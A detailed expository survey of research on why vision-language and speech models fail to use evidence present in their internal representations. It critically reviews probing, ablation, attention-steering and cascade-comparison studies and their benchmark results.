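In *Vision language models are blind*, an early and influential demonstration, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on drawings of lines, circles, squares and letters that a five-year-old could interpret. For this test, called BlindTest, they varied image size and line thickness and worded each question in two ways. The table gives the accuracy of four commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

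| Task | Random guessing | Average of the four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Which letter of a word has a red circle around it? | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
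| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count paths on a simple subway map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%. In a later revision they added Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75%, and a version of it that reasons at length before answering, which scored 71.59%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these scores are out of date, but the errors are still informative. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture of more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, presumably because five overlapping circles resemble the Olympic logo. GPT-4o counted the rows and columns of an empty grid correctly 26% of the time, but 53% when each cell contained a word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% when the circles were moved apart, so it had understood the question.

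The researchers then looked for the missing evidence in two small open models, Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion parameters) and LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion). They averaged each picture's patch vectors into a single vector and trained a linear probe on these averages, once before the connector and once after it.

| Model and task | Probe before the connector | Probe after the connector | The model's own answers |
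|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision, crossing lines | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, two circles | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, crossing lines | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |

On the crossing lines, both models answered at about the level of chance, although a simple formula could recover the right answer from the vectors that their language cores received. The encoder and connector therefore had not erased the crossings. The result also counts against Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' suggestion that models fail because the encoder processes the picture before any question arrives and so misses what matters. In these two models, the vectors contained the answer even though the encoder had no access to the question.

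The comparison somewhat favors the probes over the language core. The circle probe learned from 8,880 labeled pictures of two circles and the line probe from 4,410 labeled pictures of lines, while the models had no such training. The probes may have found a pattern in the vectors that the core was never trained to use. If so, the core could perhaps learn to use it, and the failure would come from training rather than design.

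The 0.5-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision have identical image encoders, but the larger version was much better at naming the circled letter. This difference also points to the language core. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that a large language core may do some of the visual processing itself.

### Following the evidence through the layers

In 2025 several groups did similar studies using visual tasks more ordinary than interpreting geometric drawings. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) conclude that performance is limited mainly by the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. They tested models on six tasks that depend more on vision than on knowledge. In one, the model gets a picture with a marked point and a second picture with four points labeled A to D, and has to say which of the four corresponds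 to the marked one. If the marked point is the tip of a cat's ear, for example, the right answer is the tip of another cat's ear. Models often did no better than chance, although the image encoder's vectors alone were good enough to find the right point.

Fu and colleagues probed the visual vectors at every layer of the language core and got an accuracy similar to the encoder's, so loss of information between layers was not the main cause of the gap. They also tested whether the prompt's wording was the cause by training a series of extra vectors to place before the question. This helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

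*Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, by Liu and colleagues, traces image tokens through the language model and reports a less even pattern across layers. The information in the tokens that is useful for finding corresponding points rises sharply after the first third of the layers, then falls steadily. At their best layer, the tokens compare well with strong image encoders on this task, so the language model seems to improve the visual representation for a while before losing part of it. A language model that draws on the image tokens mainly in its last layers would use a worse representation than it had earlier.

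Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared the encoder, the connector and the output of the language core in several older open models. The results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe on the connector | Probe on the core's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
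| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The dog breeds are the clearest case of unused evidence. A probe identified the breed from the connector's output in almost 90% of pictures, but the model chose the right breed in only about 20% on a multiple-choice test where random guessing would get about 7%. A larger language core narrowed this gap but did not close it. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5, answered 31% of the breed questions correctly with a 7-billion-parameter core and 49% with a 34-billion-parameter core, while probes on the connector stayed near 87%.

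Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples (0.17%) concern dog breeds. The language model was trained on plenty of text about beagles, and the encoder gives beagles distinctive vectors, but few training examples link those vectors to the word "beagle". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model with more breed examples.

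### What a successful or failed probe proves

The pattern reverses in the last row of the table, where the written answers about position were more accurate than the probes on the encoder and the connector. LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter core answered 74% correctly, compared with 49% for the probe on its connector. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures too little about spatial arrangement and that the core makes up for some of the loss.

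But a language core can't create evidence that its input lacks. A text-only copy of the core, given the same questions without pictures, scored 25.6%, about the level of chance, so lucky guesses don't explain the 74% either. The image tokens must therefore have contained information about position that the probe failed to find. The probe probably missed it because the researchers averaged the vectors of all patches before training the probe. A picture of a cup above a plate and a picture of the plate above the cup may have nearly identical averages, although the separate patch vectors show clearly which object is where. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

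*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) tests more directly what a language core can add. In three models built on CLIP, the researchers switched off parts of the attention that passes information between image vectors. These vectors normally contain object information in a form that the core can use without further processing. When the researchers weakened them, the core largely made up for the damage. This is the reverse of a utilization failure, because the core can combine scattered visual evidence into a right answer. The same kind of core can also fail to use information about a dog's breed, so whether it makes good use of visual evidence seems to depend on the task.

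A successful probe can mislead too. With enough labeled examples and a long enough vector, a classifier may learn accidental features of its training pictures. Chandhok and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the labels at random as a control, so that a picture of a beagle might be labeled "poodle". If a probe did well with the shuffled labels, its success with the true ones would mean little. The control does not catch every shortcut. If most pictures of huskies show snow, a probe can identify huskies by the snow and still fail on shuffled labels.

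Even when a probe actually recovers a fact from the image representation, the language model may not be able to use it. For example, a probe may identify an animal's breed from a vector at the connector, but the language model can't use the breed if its attention draws on other components of that vector. Only an intervention, such as an ablation, can establish whether an answer depends on particular evidence.

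### How many errors are utilization failures?

Individual tasks don't reveal how common such failures are overall. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate their share among a model's errors. For a question about an image, let $\phi = 1$ if the model's internal vectors contain enough evidence for the right answer and $\phi = 0$ if they don't. The quantity they want is

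$$\mu = P(\phi = 1 \mid \text{the answer is wrong}),$$

the share of errors that are utilization failures. The remaining $1-\mu$ are representation failures. Nobody can observe $\phi$, so they estimate it with a probe called VELens, which applies the logit lens to image tokens.

Suppose the question is "What is the color of the car?", the car is yellow, and people have drawn a box around it. At each layer, VELens takes every image token inside the box and ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the token's vector supports each word. Suppose one token ranks "white" 80th, "yellow" 120th, "red" 900th, "blue" 2,000th and "green" 5,100th. Its score is 3/4 because three of the four competing colors rank below "yellow". VELens averages the scores over the box at each layer, and a logistic regression trained on labeled examples uses these averages to predict whether the vectors support "yellow".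 A similar detector checks for the car itself. VELens reports evidence only if it detects both the car and its color.

Veikherman and colleagues tested two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 6,074 photographs with questions about color, material and shape. They evaluated the probe by ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attribute that is present higher than one that is absent. The best combination of detectors reached 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where guessing would give 0.5. The probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of the questions LLaVA answered wrongly and 70.0% of those Qwen answered wrongly.

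Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added random noise to the pixels of the object and applied the same probe again. An example with invented figures shows how the bound works. Among 100 errors, the probe finds no evidence in 16. After the researchers add the noise, it finds none in 69. They now assume that on pictures whose vectors truly lack the evidence, the probe would report "no evidence" at least as often as on the noisy ones, which is 69% of the time. If there were $R$ representation failures, the probe would then have flagged at least $0.69R$ of them. It flagged 16 cases in all, so

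$$0.69R \le 16, \qquad R \le 23.2.$$

At most 23 of the 100 errors are representation failures, and at least $1 - 16/69$, or about 77%, are utilization failures. The study's bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The lower bound depends on the assumption about the 69%, which nobody can check directly because it concerns pictures for which $\phi = 0$. If the probe recognized only 40% of true representation failures, the 16 flagged cases would be consistent with up to 40 such failures, and the lower bound would fall from 77% to 60%.

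The object is still recognizable at the noise level that Veikherman and colleagues used, so some of the noisy pictures probably contain the evidence and the probe correctly detects it there, which makes 69% a cautious figure. But the assumption is open to doubt, because noise over the whole object is very different from the ordinary way in which a model lacks evidence. If a fire hydrant is too far away for the encoder to record its color, the vectors may still support the word "hydrant", and with it "red". The probe could then indicate evidence for red that is only an association. When the model wrongly gives the typical color for an object of an unusual color, the same association would lead the probe to indicate no evidence, so the effect could go in either direction.

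The dataset's labels may also explain some of the apparent failures. Veikherman and colleagues shortened the list of options by merging many descriptions, so beige counts as white, off-white as gray, and an octagonal object as triangular. A model that calls a beige wall "brown" or an octagonal sign "round" is marked wrong, although a person might well give the same answer. The probe, unlike the model, was trained on examples labeled this way, so it could match a label that the model had no way to predict. The study would count this as a utilization failure. LLaVA got 39% of the questions wrong, which is a lot for questions about color, material and shape, so disagreements over labels may make up a noticeable part of its errors.

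The main finding probably holds in a weaker form despite these doubts. Even if the true share for Qwen were well below 61%, utilization failures would still make up a large group of the errors on simple questions about a visible object. The estimate doesn't extend to other kinds of question. Veikherman and colleagues note that VELens can't currently handle counting or relations between objects. The balance between encoding and utilization failures can also be quite different on other tasks. On the Turing Eye Test, retraining the encoder fixed nearly all the failures, while retraining the core fixed almost none. Both models in the study have about 7 billion parameters, and outsiders can't apply this kind of probe to GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

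### Blurring the part of the picture that matters

Instead of looking for evidence inside the model, a researcher can damage the evidence in the picture and observe whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures this with the Visual Sensitivity Index. Software picks out the main noun in the question, locates that object in the picture and blurs it. The index then compares the model's next-token probabilities before the blur, $p$, with those after it, $p'$:

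$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens $y$. The index is 0 when the blur changes nothing and grows as the two distributions diverge. For example, a model asked "Is there a dog in the picture?" might give "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.20. If the blur lowers "yes" to 0.40, the index is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.33$. If it lowers "yes" only to 0.70, the index is 0.026.

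Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question when the index is below 0.05. A fall from 0.80 to 0.66 still meets this standard, so insensitive answers can change a little. Zhang tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5, Idefics3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three sets of questions, including POPE and MMVP. When Zhang blurred only the region relevant to the question, between 40% and 97% of the questions fell below the threshold, depending on the model and the question set. Zhang compared this with blurring the whole picture for only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 200 questions. Blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of them below the threshold, while blurring the whole picture left about 6%. The models do depend on the picture, but often not on the part that the question is about.

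Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.40, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. Insensitivity therefore depends on the question and the picture as well as the model.

According to Zhang, the encoder registers the damage but the language core does not pass it on. The test used 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. For each of the six models, a linear probe on the encoder told blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's most probable next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the pictures. Zhang subtracts the second number from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and language core.

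This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the probe shows that the encoder records sharpness, not that it encodes the answer to the question. A blurred dog is usually still recognizable, so "yes" is still the correct answer. To find a utilization failure, Zhang would need a probe for the answer itself, such as whether a dog is present, and pictures in which the edit changes the correct answer.

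The gap, probe accuracy minus change rate, is also hard to interpret. A probe choosing between "blurred" and "clean" scores about 0.50 by guessing, while an answer that never changes has a change rate of 0. If Qwen3-VL's encoder recorded nothing about the blur, its probe would score about 0.50 and its change rate would still be 0.024. The gap would then be 0.48 with no hidden evidence, compared with the reported 0.71. A change rate of 1 is also the wrong target, since the answer should change only where the blur removes something the answer depends on.

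Zhang selected the 83 pictures because Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed on them, so its low change rate, two pictures out of 83, follows almost directly from the selection. On a matching set where the output did change, the probes detected the blur more accurately, at 86% to 91%. Zhang takes this to show that the probes work well, but it also suggests that the blur was less visible in the original 83, for instance because the object was small or had little texture to lose.

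Some of the insensitive answers are surely reasonable. POPE also includes questions about absent objects, yet the software found a region to blur in more than 97% of the benchmark's pictures. If a picture contains no fork, any region labeled "fork" must show something else, and blurring it should not change the correct answer, "no". The background can also supply the answer, and a model that relies on it when the object is blurred is still using visual evidence. In a test by Chandhok and colleagues, InstructBLIP correctly named 41.7% of objects when they were reduced to silhouettes in their original surroundings, but only 19.4% when the silhouettes were on a white background.

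Two thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to the 500 POPE questions were a meaningless repeated string. Zhang left these out when measuring accuracy but kept them when measuring sensitivity, so part of that model's result may come from a fault in the test setup.

The index still usefully describes behavior, and a low value is sometimes a warning sign. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the fifth of the sample with the lowest sensitivity and none in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP the relation was reversed, with 15% wrong in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. The index predicted errors best for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on mathematics and science questions, where Zhang blurred the whole picture. The AUCs there were 0.85 and 0.87, but they come from only 34 and 46 questions. Across the three sets of perceptual questions the AUC was typically between 0.45 and 0.60, so low sensitivity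 alone is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

### Objects without names and comparisons between pictures

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models fail to use available visual evidence because they turn what they process into words early and then reason with the words. To find the same object in two pictures, a model can label it "teapot" in the first and look for a teapot in the second. This shortcut fails for two irregular shapes that would both get the label "blob", even when their vectors are clearly different.

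The experiments support this account. Models did much better with things that have names than with things that don't, although probes found enough information in the vectors in both cases. The researchers then taught the models made-up names for new shapes, and most of the difference disappeared. The names were arbitrary, so they contained no information about the shapes, but they gave the model labels to compare.

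Models trained directly on the matching task did better than models trained on names, even though their vectors were harder to sort by name. A language core can therefore learn to compare visual details without first translating them into words. The failure seems to be learned in training, since most training examples reward a model for naming what is in a picture and few reward it for comparing shapes that have no names.

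This account also fits several of the earlier results. There is no common word for a particular small gap between two circles, and the nearest familiar concept for six overlapping circles is a logo with five. Fu and colleagues' task of finding corresponding points also requires the core to keep detail from one picture available while it processes another. Dog breeds have names, but the core has rarely seen those names paired with pictures. The language prior also contributes, since Fu and colleagues found that the models' multiple-choice answers partly resembled the answers given without any picture.

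### Directing attention to the evidence

If a model has the evidence and doesn't use it, making the evidence more prominent should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by changing the attention of the question's tokens. In every layer, attention gives each earlier token a raw score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers added a constant, $\alpha = 2$, to the raw scores of all image tokens inside the box around the object. This multiplies their weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before the shares are calculated. If the object originally received 10% of the attention, its new share is

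$$\frac{7.4 \times 0.10}{7.4 \times 0.10 + 0.90} \approx 0.45.$$

The change corrected 25.2% of the errors for which VELens had found evidence and 12% of those for which it had not. This result supports the diagnosis better than the probe alone, because it comes from an intervention and the two groups responded differently. Extra attention can't supply missing evidence, so the 12% means either that the probe missed some evidence or that the change altered some answers arbitrarily and a few of the new ones were right by luck. If luck accounts for a similar share in the other group, the change recovered unused evidence in only about 13% of those errors. Three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the experiment doesn't show whether the evidence in them was usable.

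The change also made 4.74% of the right answers wrong. If a model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly, and evidence was detected in 33 of its 39 errors, these rates would mean about nine answers corrected and about three made wrong. A stronger change, with $\alpha = 3$, made almost 10% of the right answers wrong. The method also requires the object's location, which a user's question normally doesn't give, so Veikherman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. No single layer would be enough either, because in Qwen, evidence about material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence about color rose sharply only near the end.

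Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use the model's own attention in the deeper layers, rather than a hand-drawn box, to find the regions that contain the evidence. They then mask the image selectively so that those regions stand out. The method requires no training, and they report consistent gains in accuracy for models from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL). It can only help when the deeper layers attend to the right place.

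Users of a closed model can't change its attention, but they can edit the image. When Chandhok and colleagues blurred everything except the object to be named, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 74.2%. The accuracy of the probe on its encoder rose more, from 77.5% to 87.8%, so the written answers reflected only part of the improvement. Veikherman and colleagues blurred the surroundings in the same way for questions about color, material and shape, and LLaVA's error rate fell only from 39.2% to 36.6%. Longer reasoning is not a reliable substitute for editing the image. On BlindTest, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than the ordinary one, and QVQ, an open reasoning model, scored almost 12 points lower than Qwen2-VL, the model it was built from.

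## Whether speech models hear more than the transcript

A transcript leaves out most of what a recording contains besides the words, such as tone of voice, pauses, and perhaps a second voice or an alarm in the background. A speech model receives the whole recording but may answer as if it had received only the words. If its internal vectors contain the tone but its answer doesn't reflect it, this is a utilization failure, like LLaVA's failure to name dog breeds that a probe could identify. Many tasks wouldn't reveal the problem because the words are enough to complete them.

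### What sound adds to the words

A transcript is enough to tell whether a news item is about football, but not whether "Great job" was a compliment or an insult. *Towards Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Speech Understanding* (2026) tests speech models on 14 dimensions. Most of them, including age, accent, pitch, rhythm, emotion and background sound, are hard or impossible to recover from written words.

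Billa defines the difference with information theory. Let $A$ be the recording, $T$ the transcript that a speech recognizer makes from it, and $Y$ the right answer. The acoustic surplus of a task is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I(A;Y)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose people say "Great job" sincerely half the time and sarcastically half the time. There is one bit of uncertainty about which they mean. The transcript is the same in both cases, so $I(T;Y) = 0$. If the tone always reveals the meaning, $I(A;Y) = 1$ and the surplus is one bit. For the topic of a clearly spoken news item, the two terms are about equal and the surplus is close to zero. It can't be negative, because the recognizer makes the transcript from the recording and can't add information about the answer.

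Billa calls a task text-sufficient if the audio contains almost no relevant information that the transcript lacks, and text-insufficient otherwise. Which category a task falls into depends partly on the speech recognizer. If the recognizer drops the word "not", the transcript is missing relevant information even for a task about the plain meaning of a sentence. Ordinary recognizers omit much of what is in the audio. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found that Whisper's transcripts of test calls omitted 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds.

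A recording contains more information than its transcript, but a model may use none of the surplus. To find out how much models use, Billa compared them with cascades, in which a speech recognizer writes a transcript and a text-only language model answers from it. The speaker's tone can't affect a cascade's answer except through what the recognizer writes down.

### Measuring agreement

Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis is that on text-sufficient tasks, a speech model and a cascade with the same language core give the same answer to each item, including the same wrong answers. This is an empirical claim that speech models in effect transcribe a recording and then reason from the words. It doesn't follow from the definition of the surplus alone, because two systems can have the same information and use it differently.

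The test covered the speech models Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of the three open models, Billa built a matched cascade from Whisper and the text model the speech model was built on. Gemini's core isn't available separately, so Billa compared Gemini with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. A fifth cascade used a smaller Whisper.

Four of the six tasks could be solved from the text alone: trivia, news topic classification (AG News), film review sentiment (SST-2) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). The audio for these was synthetic speech. The other two used clips from television shows and tested whether a model could identify the speaker's emotion (MELD) or detect sarcasm (MUStARD).

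Similar accuracy doesn't show that two systems work alike, since they may be right about different items. Billa therefore measured agreement item by item with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Here is an invented example with 100 film reviews:

| | Cascade: positive | Cascade: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Speech model: positive | 45 | 5 |
| Speech model: negative | 10 | 40 |

The systems agree on 85 reviews, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. The speech model answers "positive" 50% of the time and the cascade 55%. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on a share $p_e = 0.50 \times 0.55 + 0.50 \times 0.45 = 0.50$ of the reviews. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

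$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Two accurate systems get a fairly high kappa because both are usually right. If each is right on 85% of items in a balanced four-way task and their errors are unrelated, kappa is about 0.64. Their errors are therefore more informative than kappa alone.

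### Where speech models behave like cascades

Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked among the three wrong topics at random. The transcript was correct in 81% of these cases, including the iTunes story sorted under business. But on sentiment, two thirds of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript, which is plausible because losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

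This comparison depends heavily on the cascade using the same language model as the speech model. One commonsense question asked what people do while playing the guitar. The expected answer was "singing", but Ultravox and its matched cascade both chose "music". A cascade built on another language model might well have chosen "singing", and the difference would have looked like an effect of the audio. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement (kappa) was 0.65 with the Qwen2.5 cascade and 0.78 with the matched one. Billa gives this difference of 0.13 as the largest distortion caused by an unmatched language model, but the difference on sarcasm was larger, with kappa rising from 0.25 to 0.55.

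Agreement was lower on emotion and sarcasm, as the hypothesis predicts, but a lower kappa is weak evidence that a model uses tone, because less accurate systems agree less often anyway. On emotion, Ultravox's kappa with its matched cascade was 0.52. If seven emotions were equally common and the systems were right 40% and 52% of the time with unrelated errors, kappa would be only about 0.13. So even on a task meant to require tone, Ultravox's answers were much closer to those of the cascade, which has no access to tone, than accuracy alone would explain.

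### Different from a cascade, but no better

| Task | Random guessing | Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 25% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Sentiment | 50% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Commonsense | 20% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 80.2% |
| Emotion | 14% | 51.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 51.9% |
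| Sarcasm | 50% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

Qwen2-Audio differed most from its cascade. Giving the cascade the same language model as Qwen2-Audio lowered their agreement on sentiment from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.54, and on sarcasm kappa was only 0.05. This could mean that Qwen2-Audio was responding to tone, but its accuracy on sarcasm was barely above chance, and near-random answers would also produce a kappa near zero.

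Phi-4-Multimodal agreed well with its cascade on news topics (0.85) but poorly on emotion (0.23), where it scored only 30.2%. Billa suggests that the model discards the sounds that indicate emotion, but did not probe the model's internal vectors. Alternatively, the core may have received these sounds but not been trained to name them. The comparison with the cascade is also imperfect, because Phi-4-Multimodal adds its speech LoRA to the core when it processes audio, while the cascade uses the core without it.

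The cascade scored 51.8% on emotion, which suggests that the words alone can answer much of a "tone" test. For example, a transcript is enough to tell that a sitcom character who shouts "I can't believe you did this!" is probably angry or surprised. But the table doesn't establish that cascades are better than speech models at emotion, because the cascade and the open models have different language cores. Matched cascades remove this confound. Likewise, Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm might come from its use of tone or from a better language core.

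*PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, is less favorable to cascades. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 scored 53.9%, the best open speech models scored near or above that, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.5%. The systems again differ in their core language models, which could explain part of the gap. But if the recognizer transcribes a dialect badly, even a good language model has little to work from, so the advantage of a cascade depends on whether its recognizer can transcribe the speech it will receive.

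### Noise

Billa also mixed the sound of several people talking into the recordings. When this babble was as strong as the speaker's voice (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels), the Qwen2.5 cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points across the text-sufficient tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

In the most striking case, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4% on clean audio to 80.2% at 0 decibels, while the cascade lost only 2.6 points. Gemini went from leading by 2.0 points to trailing by 5.6, so someone choosing a system by its scores on clean audio would have chosen the worse one for a noisy room.

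Whisper was trained on a large, varied set of recordings, which probably explains much of the cascade's resistance to noise. But Qwen2-Audio's encoder is derived from Whisper too, so the encoder alone can't explain the difference. Whisper's decoder, which speech models leave out, may also help, since it was trained to turn noisy vectors into plausible words. Billa did not test this, and used only one kind of noise with two synthetic voices. The result is a reason to test current models in noise, but it doesn't predict how they would do, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old.

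### A transcript inside the model

Similar answers could come from different internal processes, so Billa looked inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with the logit lens. In the early layers, the lens produced almost none of the spoken words. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the tokens it produced appeared in the true transcript. For a passage that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". For Qwen2-Audio, the share was at most 23%, and the output included fragments in several languages.

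Billa tested whether these words were enough for an answer by giving the text from Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of its language core. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's (a kappa of 0.94). A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, kappa was only 0.14, and the copy was right 51% of the time, compared with 84% for Ultravox. Ultravox's vectors must therefore contain much more of the sentence than the lens can turn into words.

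Billa then tested whether the models need this information by erasing sets of directions from their vectors. These are the results for Ultravox:

| Directions removed | Number | News topic | Sentiment | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% |
| Those that predict the first spoken word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Those that predict the sequence of letters | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 3.1% |
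| Those that predict how often each letter occurs | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 3.1% |
| Random | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
| Those that predict pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% |

Removing the first set of text directions destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random directions hardly affected performance on topics and sentiment. Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation. The result supports this, but the scores of 0% are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that had lost the spoken words but could still follow instructions would guess, scoring about 50% on a two-way question. A score of 0% suggests that Ultravox stopped giving valid answers. Billa erased the directions throughout, including while the model was writing its answer, so the erasure may also have removed directions the model needs to write text. Removing random directions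 doesn't control for this. A cleaner test would erase the text directions only at the audio tokens and check that the model could still answer typed questions.

The same experiment gives only weak evidence about tone. A linear probe could still recover loudness and, less accurately, pitch from Ultravox's last layers, but erasing both lowered its accuracy on emotion by only three points. Accuracy fell by 18 points for Qwen2-Audio, which Billa takes as a sign that the model partly uses sound. But erasing random directions lowered its accuracy on the same task by 24 points, though many more directions were removed, so its emotion answers may be easily disrupted by any erasure.

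### Emotion when the words are neutral

Television dialogue mixes tone with telling words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, separated them in a benchmark called LISTEN, which has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. In one part, speakers say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In others, the words and the voice express the same emotion, or they conflict as in sarcasm, or there are no words at all, only sounds such as laughs and sighs. The table shows accuracy when the models received only the recording:

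| Recording | Always naming the most common emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 26.5% | 36.6% | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds | 32.6% | 22.7% | 21.0% | 15.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that such models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". The first row suggests a milder conclusion. The words there give no clue to the emotion, so a model can only detect it from the sound. A model could also get some answers right by luck, for example by answering "neutral" very often, and the researchers calculated how much accuracy this would produce. If a model gives answer $i$ with frequency $p_i$ and $i$ is right with frequency $q_i$, guesses made with the same frequencies but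 without regard to the audio would be right in a share $\sum_i p_i q_i$ of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is 12.8%, far below its actual accuracy of 34.9%. The model does detect emotion in a voice, but poorly, and it answers "neutral" much too often.

Giving a model a transcript along with the recording can also reduce its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the neutral sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when the transcript was added.

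The poor scores on laughs and sighs are harder to interpret. The recordings were cut from acted scenes, and a single sigh may not be enough to tell whether the character was sad or frustrated. Chen and colleagues report only guessing baselines and no human score, so it is unclear how well a person could identify the emotion from the sounds alone.

How much sound adds to a transcript also depends on what is being judged. *StanceBench* (2026) tests how well models judge a speaker's attitude toward others. In that test, a transcript-based system built on IBM's Granite separated compassionate from uncompassionate speech with an AUC of 0.87, but its AUC for honesty was 0.50, no better than guessing.

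### Whispers that a probe detects and the model ignores

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed information about tone through several open models to find where it gets lost, which LISTEN doesn't show. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispering. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing a voice.

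The probes identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy in the later layers of the encoders, compared with 14% for guessing. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy was still about 79% after the connector and remained there through the last layer of the language core. But when asked to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio named the right style only 20% of the time.

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|
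| Whispering | 1.2% | 93.9% |
| Laughing | 17.4% | 85.1% |
| Happy | 13.6% | 44.0% |
| Sad | 3.8% | 30.4% |
| Confused | 1.0% | 3.8% |
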